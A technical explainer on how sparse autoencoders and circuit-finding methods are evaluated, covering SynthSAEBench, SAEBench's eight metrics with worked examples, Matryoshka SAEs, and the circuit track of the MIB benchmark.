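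SAEs with 8,192 latents looked no better than SAEs with 4,096 on the usual proxies, reconstruction and sparsity, but they did better on coverage and board reconstruction.

### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

*SynthSAEBench*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, generates activations directly instead of taking them from a network. The standard version has 16,384 feature directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees that imitate how concepts nest. Each tree has 85 features, with one general feature at the top, four below it, 16 below those and 64 at the bottom.

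A program draws each activation in four steps:

1. It draws a random number for every feature from a bell curve and activates the feature if the number is above a threshold. A threshold of 0.25 activates a feature 40% of the time, the highest rate in the benchmark, and one of 3.29 activates it once in 2,000 draws, the lowest. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to appear together.
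2. It draws a strength for each active feature, with an average between 4 and 5.
3. It applies the rules of the trees. A feature can be active only if the one above it is, and only one feature in each group of siblings can be active at a time.
4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength, adds up the results and adds a small fixed offset.

The features have no names, but a tree with "animal" at the top and "dog" and "bird" below it can serve as an example. Suppose the first two steps activate "animal" with a strength of 5.5, and both "dog" and "bird" with a strength of 4. The program picks one of the siblings at random, say "dog", and switches off the other. It then multiplies the strength of "dog" by the strength of "animal" divided by its average. If that average is 5, "dog" ends up at 4 × 5.5/5 = 4.4. If "animal" had been inactive, the program would have switched off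 both siblings. These rules make the lower features rarer, so the program starts them at higher rates to compensate. On average, 34 features are active at once.

### Scoring directions and timing

The main score for directions is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that line up and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose an SAE has two latents and the data have three features, with these similarities:

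| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Latent 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Both latents are closest to A, but each feature can be paired with only one latent. The best pairing is latent 1 with B and latent 2 with A, so the MCC is (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75. Without the one-to-one rule, an SAE could score well by learning the same feature many times.

The other main score, F1, measures whether a latent is active at the right times. Suppose A is active in 100 of 10,000 activations. Latent 2 is active in 120, including 90 of those 100. Its precision, the share of its activity that is correct, is 90/120 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of A's appearances that it catches, is 90/100 = 0.9. F1 combines the two:

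F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.82

Accuracy would be misleading here because a latent that was never active would be right 99% of the time, even though its F1 would be 0. The benchmark calculates F1 for each latent against the feature closest to it, then averages over all latents. Latent 1 would therefore also be scored against A. To catch such duplication, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also count how many different features the latents match. Here two latents match one feature, so the uniqueness score is 0.5.

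### What SynthSAEBench found

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each. They used fewer latents than there were features because they expect SAEs on real models to have fewer latents than features too. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. It trains nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages the first latents to learn general concepts. Probes trained on the correct labels averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. An SAE may not be able to match the probes because it gets no labels, but their score shows that the activations contained enough information for a much better result.

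Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better than any other design but did poorly on MCC and F1. It chooses the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the same features overlap more. As the overlap increased, the other designs reconstructed the activations less well, but Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better even as its MCC and F1 fell. They concluded that its flexible way of choosing latents lets it exploit accidental overlaps between directions without learning the features. A team that compared the five designs on reconstruction alone would have picked Matching Pursuit.

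### How much a failure or a success counts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. The superposition hypothesis is true by construction in this benchmark but may be only partly true of a real model, so a design that fails the benchmark is unlikely to work on a real model. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method for finding circuits is unlikely to explain a large model if it can't find one algorithm in a tiny network.

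The argument is strong as long as the test is easier than the real problem, but the test isn't easier in every respect. In SynthSAEBench, a feature's similarity to its closest neighbor averages about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is typical of a small language model with a billion features. By their calculation, the average would be below 0.1 in a model with 6,000 dimensions, even with ten trillion features. An SAE that fails the test because features overlap might therefore do better on a larger model.

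Success is much weaker evidence, because it can depend on structure the builders chose. Matryoshka led on SynthSAEBench but was among the three designs that recovered few true directions in the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues. In that test, features occurred independently and were not arranged in trees, which may have removed the advantage of learning general concepts first. Making all features equally common raised TopK's recovery from 43% to 99.9%. On SynthSAEBench, the standard SAE design had the best MCC once Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features' strengths vary much more. They acknowledge that nobody knows which settings are right for a language model.

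A model may not use a feature even if a method recovers it correctly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) argues that only an intervention can establish whether the model uses it. SynthSAEBench can't test this, because no network computes anything from its activations. InterpBench can, but *MIB* calls its tasks relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. *MIB* also includes a network with a known circuit.

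The best evidence that SynthSAEBench scores carry over to real models is that they reproduce patterns researchers had already seen in those models. On language models, too, Matryoshka did well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit did poorly despite good reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew of these results beforehand, so the match is less convincing than a successful prediction. It also shows agreement only with SAEBench, not with success at finding or fixing dangerous behavior. Chanin later used SynthSAEBench to check whether SAEBench's own scores were reliable.

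## How SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders

SAEBench scores SAEs on real language models, where nobody knows the true features, so Karvonen and colleagues use eight metrics, each for a property that a good SAE should have. To compare seven designs, they trained more than 200 SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and target L0 values between 20 and 640. Each SAE works on activations from a middle layer of either Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, or Pythia-160M, which is less than a tenth of its size. All the SAEs trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so a difference in score should come from the design, the number of latents or the sparsity.

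| Metric | Group | What it measures | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Reconstruction | How well the model predicts text from the SAE's output | Proxy |
| Automated interpretability | Interpretability | How well an AI judge can predict where a latent is active | Proxy |
| Sparse probing | Concept detection | How well one latent detects a labeled concept | Diagnostic |
| Feature absorption | Concept detection | How much of a general concept has moved into more specific latents | Diagnostic |
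| RAVEL | Feature disentanglement | Whether an edit changes one fact and leaves related facts alone | Resembles a practical task |
| Unlearning | Feature disentanglement | How much dangerous knowledge an edit suppresses | Resembles a practical task |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Feature disentanglement | How much bias an edit removes from a classifier | Resembles a practical task |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Feature disentanglement | Whether removing one concept leaves others intact | Proxy |

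Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic and most of the other tasks as practically relevant, but only RAVEL, unlearning and SCR resemble something a person might want to do to a model.

After setup, SAEBench takes about 110 minutes to score an SAE with 16,000 latents on one consumer graphics card, and RAVEL accounts for 45 of those minutes. In a comment on the December 2024 announcement, Adam Karvonen estimated that training six such SAEs on 200 million tokens would cost about $1 in computing. A small team can therefore train and score a new design within a day or so, which helps explain why Chanin could call SAEBench the de facto standard by 2026.

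### Loss recovered and automated interpretability

Loss recovered is the scale on which Gao and colleagues' SAE preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. H_orig is the loss of the unaltered model, H* is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is the loss with zeros in place of the activation. If these are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the score is (2.7 − 12.5) / (2.5 − 12.5) = 0.98. This is close to a perfect score of 1, even though a rise of 0.2 in the loss means that the model typically gives the correct token about 18% less probability than before. The score is high because zeros raise the loss by 10, and a rise of 0.2 is small by comparison.

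The score also means little without L0. Karvonen and colleagues included principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, as a baseline. It reconstructs the activations perfectly but doesn't simplify them, because it uses about as many components at once as each activation has numbers (2,304 in Gemma-2-2B).

To score automated interpretability, SAEBench gives the language model GPT-4o mini texts that activate a latent, with the activating tokens marked, and has it write a description of the latent. A judge then receives the description and 14 unmarked texts, four that activate the latent and ten random ones, and predicts which activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, and SAEBench repeats the procedure for 1,000 latents. If none of the random texts activates the latent, a judge that predicted no activation for every text would still be right about ten of the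 14, or 71%.

A latent can be easy to describe without revealing anything the model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues showed this by training SAEs on two versions of the model Pythia-1B, one fully trained and one with random weights. SAEs on the trained version scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability.

### Sparse probing

Sparse probing follows Gao and colleagues' test of how well single latents detect labeled concepts. SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a product review is favorable. For each task, SAEBench averages every latent's activation over the tokens of a text and picks the latent whose average differs most between positive and negative examples. It trains a classifier on that latent's average alone, using 4,000 texts, and measures the classifier's accuracy on 1,000 others. It also runs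 the test with two and five latents.

Using a single raw activation value from Gemma-2-2B, instead of a single SAE latent, gives 65% accuracy. All the SAEs scored clearly higher, but their scores were so close together that the metric hardly distinguished between designs.

The tasks also depend less on the language model's training than they seem to. A probe on the full activation reached 94% on the trained Pythia-1B and 84% on a version with random weights. Much of the information the probe uses apparently comes from the words in the text rather than from anything the model learned about them.

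### Feature absorption

The pursuit of sparsity encourages a fault called absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a more general concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an example in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S. It worked on most of them but stayed inactive on "short", although a probe showed that the activation contained the information. Another latent, which responded to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction had a small component along the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that component, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

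Training favors feature absorption because it can lower the sparsity penalty without increasing reconstruction error. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" have length 1 and are at right angles, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. An SAE with a separate latent for each concept needs two active latents with a total strength of 2. If the SAE instead tilts its "short" latent halfway toward "starts with S", that latent alone reconstructs the activation exactly, with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). L0 falls from 2 to 1, and the sparsity penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ. The merged latent never adds "starts with S" incorrectly, because "short" always starts with S.

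Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one feature could occur only together with another, it merged the two as just described. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other teams had released.

They warned that absorption makes latents unreliable for tracking behaviors such as bias or deception. An auditor who found a latent that seemed to detect lying might use it to flag lies. But it could miss an arbitrary subset of lies that more specific latents had absorbed, and the texts that activate it most strongly would not reveal the gap.

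SAEBench measures absorption on first letters, where the correct answer is easy to check:

1. The researchers train a probe for each starting letter and treat its direction as the true direction of the concept.
2. They use sparse probing to find the main latent for the letter. They add another main latent if it improves the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splitting, as when one latent detects "L" and another "l".
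3. For every test token that the probe classifies correctly, they measure how much the main latents contribute along the probe's direction (M) and how much other latents contribute (A).

If the main latents account for less than the activation's full component along that direction, the token's absorption score is A / (A + M). For "short", if the main latent contributes 1 unit (M = 1) and other latents contribute 3 (A = 3), the score is 0.75. If the main latent is inactive, the score is 1. If the main latents account for the full component, the score is 0. SAEBench averages the scores over all tokens and reports 1 minus the average, so that higher is better.

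The original test by Chanin and colleagues was stricter. It counted absorption only when the main latents were completely inactive and one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. It also stopped working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another token. The SAEBench version works at every layer and also counts partial absorption, but its published settings require no minimum contribution, so latents that point slightly toward the letter by chance can count as absorbing it.

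### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one fact in a model without disturbing related facts. In the SAEBench version, the researchers start with a model that correctly places Paris in France and gives French as the language spoken there. They run the SAE on the token "Paris" and on the token "Tokyo" in another sentence. They then copy the strengths of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, decode the result and let the model continue from the altered activation. If the selected latents represent only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French.

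The score is the average of two shares:

disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2

Cause is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute on which the answer changes as intended. Isolation is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. The score is the average of the two. If 60% of the country answers change to the new country and 90% of the other answers stay the same, the score is 0.75. An edit with no effect would have a cause of 0 and an isolation of 1, so the baseline is 0.5.

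In the original experiments on Meta's Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues found that an SAE scored 48.6% on entities it had not seen in training. The best method scored 60.1%, but it learned from examples of the answers the model should give after an edit. Even that method could not fully separate a city's country from its language, so a perfect score may be impossible for reasons unrelated to the SAE.

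SAEBench uses three attributes each of cities and Nobel Prize winners. It trains a mask to select which latents to copy, using 7,000 examples with known answers. A good score therefore shows that the SAE has latents that separate the facts, but not that a researcher could find those latents by reading their descriptions.

### Unlearning

The unlearning test comes from *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024). The test uses WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that could help someone build a weapon. A model can get many of these right by luck, so the researchers keep only the questions it answers correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for the first model they tested.

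SAEBench looks for latents that are often active on dangerous biology texts but almost never on Wikipedia articles. It takes the top 10 or 20 and, whenever one activates, sets its activation to a large negative number. It tries 16 combinations of settings and discards any that reduce accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as geography and US history, to 99% or less. From the rest, it reports the one with the lowest accuracy on the dangerous questions. Suppose that under three settings the model gets 80%, 60% and 30% of the dangerous questions right, and 99.8%, 99.2% and 95% of the unrelated ones. SAEBench discards the third setting because its accuracy on unrelated questions is too low, and scores the SAE on the second, which suppressed 40% of the dangerous answers.

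The latents have to be set to negative values because setting them to zero had no effect. Farrell and colleagues illustrated this with a question about antibiotic resistance in bats and a latent that responded to text about natural selection. The model still chose the correct answer, A, when the latent was set to zero, but switched to a wrong answer, C, when it was set to about −20, both times with more than 99% confidence. A model that had lost the knowledge would more likely guess, and its answers would vary with the order of the options.

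Of the eight metrics, unlearning is the most obviously connected to safety, since developers want to keep models from helping people make biological weapons. But the test covers only multiple-choice answers and doesn't try to recover the suppressed knowledge. The edit leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the SAE. Farrell and colleagues thought the approach might still help where users can reach a model only through its developer's interface.

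Farrell and colleagues compared SAEs with a rival method for unlearning, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on dangerous text. The two methods suppressed similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE edits did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects but seemed to do less to predictions of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs, or the way of using them, would have to change a lot to be competitive.

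### Spurious correlation removal

SCR is based on SHIFT, a method Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced for removing bias from a classifier. In SHIFT, a person looks through the latents that influence the classifier and switches off those that seem irrelevant to its task. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned this into a score that needs no human judgment.

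Suppose the task is to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but the training set contains only male professors and female nurses. A probe trained on it learns a mixture of profession and gender. The researchers train a separate probe to detect gender and find the latents that contribute most to it, usually 20. They set those latents to zero and test the first probe on a balanced set, in which half of each profession are women. The score compares three accuracies on the profession task:

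SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased probe's accuracy before the edit, A_abl is its accuracy afterward, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. If these are 0.72, 0.84 and 0.92, the edit raises accuracy by 0.12 out of a possible 0.20, so the score is 0.6.

In the 2024 paper, the test did not always remove the expected bias. The table gives the accuracy of biased probes on balanced data, before editing and after the best edit with any SAE.

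| Model and professions | Gender, before | Gender, after | Profession, before | Profession, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor or nurse | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-70M, architect or journalist | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor or nurse | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect or journalist | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

On Pythia-70M, the edits made the probes almost unable to detect gender and much better at recognizing professions. On Gemma-2-2B, the probes already relied mostly on profession, so removing gender could not have improved them much. The researchers instead removed profession, which made the probes better at classifying gender. This is a fair test of whether an SAE separates two concepts, but it does not produce a less biased classifier.

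SHIFT addresses a real safety problem. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* suggests using it to stop reward models (the models that score a chatbot's answers during training) from relying on undesirable features. SHIFT would be most valuable when a person reading the latents notices a bias that nobody had suspected. SCR leaves out that step, because researchers need labels for the bias before they can choose the latents. The post also questions whether the biographies are hard enough to be a useful test. In one run, a probe trained on the biased data with gender-related words deleted reached 92.7% accuracy on the balanced data, compared with 89% for a probe trained on unbiased data.

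### Targeted probe perturbation

TPP extends the idea to datasets without a built-in bias. The researchers train a probe for each of several classes, such as five professions, and find the latents that contribute most to each probe. They then set one class's latents to zero and measure how much accuracy each probe loses.

| Latents set to zero | Loss for accountant probe | Loss for architect probe | Loss for dentist probe |
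|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Architect | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Dentist | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The TPP score is the average accuracy loss for the targeted probes minus the average loss for the others. Here the targeted probes lose 0.30 and the others lose 0.03, so the score is 0.27. An SAE scores badly if its latents mix the classes, because the other probes then lose accuracy too. It also scores badly if it spreads a class over hundreds of latents, because removing 20 of them then has little effect. Karvonen and colleagues consider this a stronger test of isolation than RAVEL or unlearning, where changing a few important latents may be enough to alter the model's behavior even if many others also carry the concept.

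Two results suggest that TPP can reward something other than well-separated concepts. In the 2024 paper, an untrained SAE did relatively well, which the researchers attributed to about 9,000 of its latents being active at once. In the later comparison on Pythia-1B, SAEs on the model with random weights scored higher than SAEs on the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues cautioned against reading much into the second result, because probes on a random model start from a much lower accuracy and TPP was designed to compare SAEs on the same model.

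### Why Matryoshka SAEs did well

Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of L0: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Their reconstruction was slightly worse than that of the best designs. The design takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, and Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, developed it to reduce absorption. They divide a dictionary of 65,536 latents into five nested parts, the smallest of which is the first 2,048 latents, and training adds up the errors of the parts' separate reconstructions:

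L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents, and x̂₅ is the reconstruction from the whole dictionary. The full loss also has a small auxiliary term. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes much later. If the "short" latent absorbed the general concept, the first 2,048 latents could not represent the initial S of "short", and the error in x̂₁ would grow. Training therefore favors keeping the general latent active.

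Bussmann and colleagues compared the design with BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token but lets the count vary between tokens.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Matryoshka lost two percentage points in reconstruction but reduced absorption tenfold, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected it. This is the clearest support in SAEBench for its central claim that gains in reconstruction at a given sparsity do not reliably carry over to other qualities. Matryoshka took about 50% longer to train, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the design does not ensure that the same useful latents reappear from one training run to the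 next.

The count of five overstates Matryoshka's advantage. On the project's web page, Karvonen and colleagues describe Matryoshka as best on four of the metrics and near best on sparse probing. SCR and TPP use nearly the same procedure, and Chanin's later audit found both too unreliable to use. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka often had no advantage. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda helped write both the Matryoshka paper and SAEBench. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the design helps people with practical interpretability work.

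New designs continue to compete on these tests. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, measures absorption with the same first-letter tasks.

### Dictionary size, sparsity and training

Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability in every design, but worsened absorption and SCR in most. Bussmann and colleagues observed the likely reason in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that responded to female words, including the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily" because a new latent responded to that name instead. More latents give an SAE more opportunities to split a general concept. Matryoshka SAEs largely avoided this problem, and their SCR scores generally rose with size.

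Most designs still did worse on SCR with a larger dictionary when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents set to zero from 5 to 500. They were checking whether larger dictionaries had done worse simply because setting 20 latents to zero removes a smaller fraction of them, which might make the edit weaker. They found similar trends in SAEs with up to a million latents that Google DeepMind had released for Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B.

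No single level of sparsity was best for every metric. A low L0 often improved automated interpretability scores, while a high L0 reduced absorption and improved reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP scores. Sparse probing and SCR scores sometimes peaked at an intermediate L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

TPP and RAVEL scores were highest at an L0 above 400, well outside the usual research range of 20 to 200. One possible reason is that strong sparsity pushes an SAE to combine concepts, for example by learning one latent for "red triangle" instead of one for "red" and one for "triangle". But such combinations should lower SCR scores too, and those were not highest at a high L0. If two metrics meant to measure the same quality give different SAEs the best score, at least one of them must also depend on something else.

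Differences in how well each design is trained can also reverse a result. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, the standard ReLU design had less absorption than newer designs, and Karvonen and colleagues wrote that the field had made absorption worse by optimizing for reconstruction. After they improved their training of ReLU SAEs, ReLU had the most absorption in the March 2025 version. They believe the earlier result arose because many ReLU latents never activated.

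### Stated limits and the tasks that baselines win

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that their supervised metrics cover only concepts with reliable labels, such as professions, product categories and first letters. These are a tiny fraction of what a language model represents, and the small number of concepts makes some scores noisy. None of the concepts is a safety concept such as deception. The unlearning test was also limited, because Gemma-2-2B answered well enough for a meaningful result on only one of the existing question sets.

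On the smaller Pythia-160M, reconstruction followed the same pattern as on Gemma-2-2B, but the metrics that depend on labeled concepts did not, and Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the tests to work. If so, rankings might change again on the models that matter most for safety, which are far larger than Gemma-2-2B.

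SAEBench reports eight separate scores rather than combining them into one, because the metrics differ in scale and noise and any set of weights would be arbitrary. Automated interpretability, for example, may matter more than any other metric to someone who reads latents by hand, but it has little relevance for someone who wants to edit a model's knowledge. The drawback of separate scores is that a team with a new sparse autoencoder design can usually find some metric on which it wins.

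Baselines outperform SAEs on several of the tasks. On RAVEL, a method that learned its directions from the correct answers scored 0.87, and Karvonen and colleagues use it as an upper reference point for SAEs. They kept such tasks to cover a diverse range of criteria. This makes sense for comparing SAEs, because a task can show which of two SAEs separates concepts better even if neither is the best tool for the task. But a high score doesn't show that an SAE is better than other methods, and the SAE that scores best on unlearning may still do worse than fine-tuning.

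## How MIB scores the search for circuits and variables

SAEBench was built to compare sparse autoencoders with one another. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), presented in 2025 by Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, compares them with rival methods. *MIB* describes a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". It claims that interpretability methods should locate the parts of a network that perform a task or store a concept, and confirm by intervention that those parts cause the behavior.

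MIB has two tracks, each with a public leaderboard. In the circuit track, a method looks for the circuit that performs a whole task. In the variable track, it looks for the place where the model stores one intermediate value, such as whether to carry a one in a sum.

### Tasks, models and paired prompts

Both tracks draw on four tasks. The variable track adds the facts about cities from RAVEL.

| Task | Example | Correct answer |
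|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Mary |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 38 |
| Multiple choice | A box is brown. What color is a box? (four lettered colors) | The letter next to "brown" |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | "How does a tiger get stripes?" (four lettered options) | The letter next to "from its parents" |

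Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them heavily. They chose the other two tasks because they had been studied less, to discourage researchers from tuning methods to familiar tasks.

The four language models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million weights, to Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion. Looking for the circuit behind a task makes sense only if the model is good at that task. GPT-2 Small completes 92% of the IOI sentences correctly but answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so MIB uses it only for IOI. The circuit track has 12 combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction as separate tasks, and the easy and hard ARC questions as separate tasks too.

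Each prompt has fixed counterfactual prompts, which supply the replacement values for activation patching. In one IOI sentence, Nick and John visit a car dealership and Nick offers someone a nail. The circuit track's counterfactual is identical except that Bob offers the nail, so neither Nick nor John is the obvious recipient. The choice of counterfactual determines what patching can find, so teams that picked their own would in effect be working on different tasks.

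Teams can develop their methods on public data, but the leaderboards use a private test set. A team uploads its circuits or variable locations, and the organizers' system computes the score. The private IOI sentences contain names and objects that don't appear in the public ones, so a circuit that works only for familiar names scores lower. The private multiple-choice set has just 50 questions, so small differences in scores on it mean little.

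### Faithfulness of a single circuit

The circuit track starts from faithfulness, defined as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the full network, C is the proposed circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component takes its value from the counterfactual prompt. The measure m is the model's logit for the original prompt's answer minus its logit for the counterfactual prompt's answer. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities.

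Suppose the original prompt asks for 27 + 64, which is 91, and the counterfactual asks for 42 + 29, which is 71. The full network gives 91 a score 8 points higher than 71, so m(N) = 8. With every component patched, it gives 71 a score 8 points higher than 91, so m(∅) = −8. To test a circuit, the researchers let its connections work normally and patch all the others. If the model now gives 91 a score 4 points higher than 71, the circuit's faithfulness is (4 + 8) / (8 + 8) = 0.75.

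Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Some components push the output away from the correct answer, so a circuit that omits them can favor 91 by a wider margin than the full network does. A margin of 12 points would give a faithfulness of 1.25.

### Two scores for a range of circuit sizes

Most methods rank connections by importance, and the researcher decides how many to keep. MIB avoids depending on that decision by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and joining the results into a curve. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used faithfulness for two different purposes, so they defined two scores:

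CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

In both formulas, k is the share of connections in the circuit. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit matches the full network where the curve equals 1. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best.

A toy example with three circuit sizes shows how the scores can conflict. Each area is the sum of two strips. Each strip is 0.4 wide, and its height is the average of the heights at its two ends.

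| | f at 20% | f at 60% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Method B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

For method A, CPR is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. Method B has the better CPR because its middle circuit does the task more strongly than the full network, but method A has the better CMD because its circuits stay closer to the full network's behavior.

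CPR suits a researcher who wants to find the components that promote a behavior, while CMD suits one who wants to explain the whole procedure, including the components that suppress the behavior. Someone studying why a model gives dangerous advice on some prompts and refuses on others would need both kinds, so CMD would be the better metric.

Both scores give little weight to small circuits, even though a circuit with 1% of the connections is far easier for a person to study than one with 60%. Half of the total area lies between 50% and 100% of the connections, and only about a tenth lies below 10%. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 just because faithfulness has to rise from 0 to 1 over the last half of that range.

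The weighting of circuit sizes can change which method ranks first. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared two faithfulness curves for a grammar task. One rose from the smallest circuits onward, while the other stayed at zero until the circuit included about 1% of the components, then overshot the full model. The late curve scored higher on CPR, 1.01 to 0.94, and did slightly better on CMD. When they averaged on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight, and gave no credit for overshooting, the early curve scored higher, 0.76 to 0.59.

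### Which methods found the best circuits

The obvious way to rank connections is to patch each one separately and record how much m changes. This takes at least one model run per connection, and Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week to run.

Attribution patching estimates the same effect with far less computation. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, or slope, of m. If patching would lower an activation from 3 to 1 and the slope is 0.5, the estimated drop in m is 1. But the slope may vary between the two prompts, so EAP-IG averages it over several points between them. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, shifts the input gradually from one prompt to the other. A slower version, EAP-IG-activations, shifts the activations layer by layer.

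Mask optimization instead gives every connection an adjustable setting between on and off. Training adjusts these settings to switch off as many connections as possible while preserving the model's output. MIB's example is Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS).

The table shows CMD on the three combinations where Mueller and colleagues could run all these methods. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve on a small network with a known IOI circuit, which they trained using InterpBench's procedure.

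| Method | GPT-2, IOI (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, IOI (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (CMD) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

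Mueller and colleagues concluded that attribution and mask optimization worked best, with EAP-IG-inputs ahead on average. The evidence for attribution is broad, since EAP-IG-inputs had a CMD of 0.14 or less on every combination of model and task except those with the hard ARC questions, where it had 0.22. There is less evidence for mask optimization, because UGS needed too much memory for the larger models. Information flow routes, which compares activations without intervening on them, did worse than random on IOI in both Gemma-2 and Llama.

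Patching each connection did best on GPT-2 but badly elsewhere, though it should have been the most accurate method because it measures what attribution only estimates. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples to save time, and they noted that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together.

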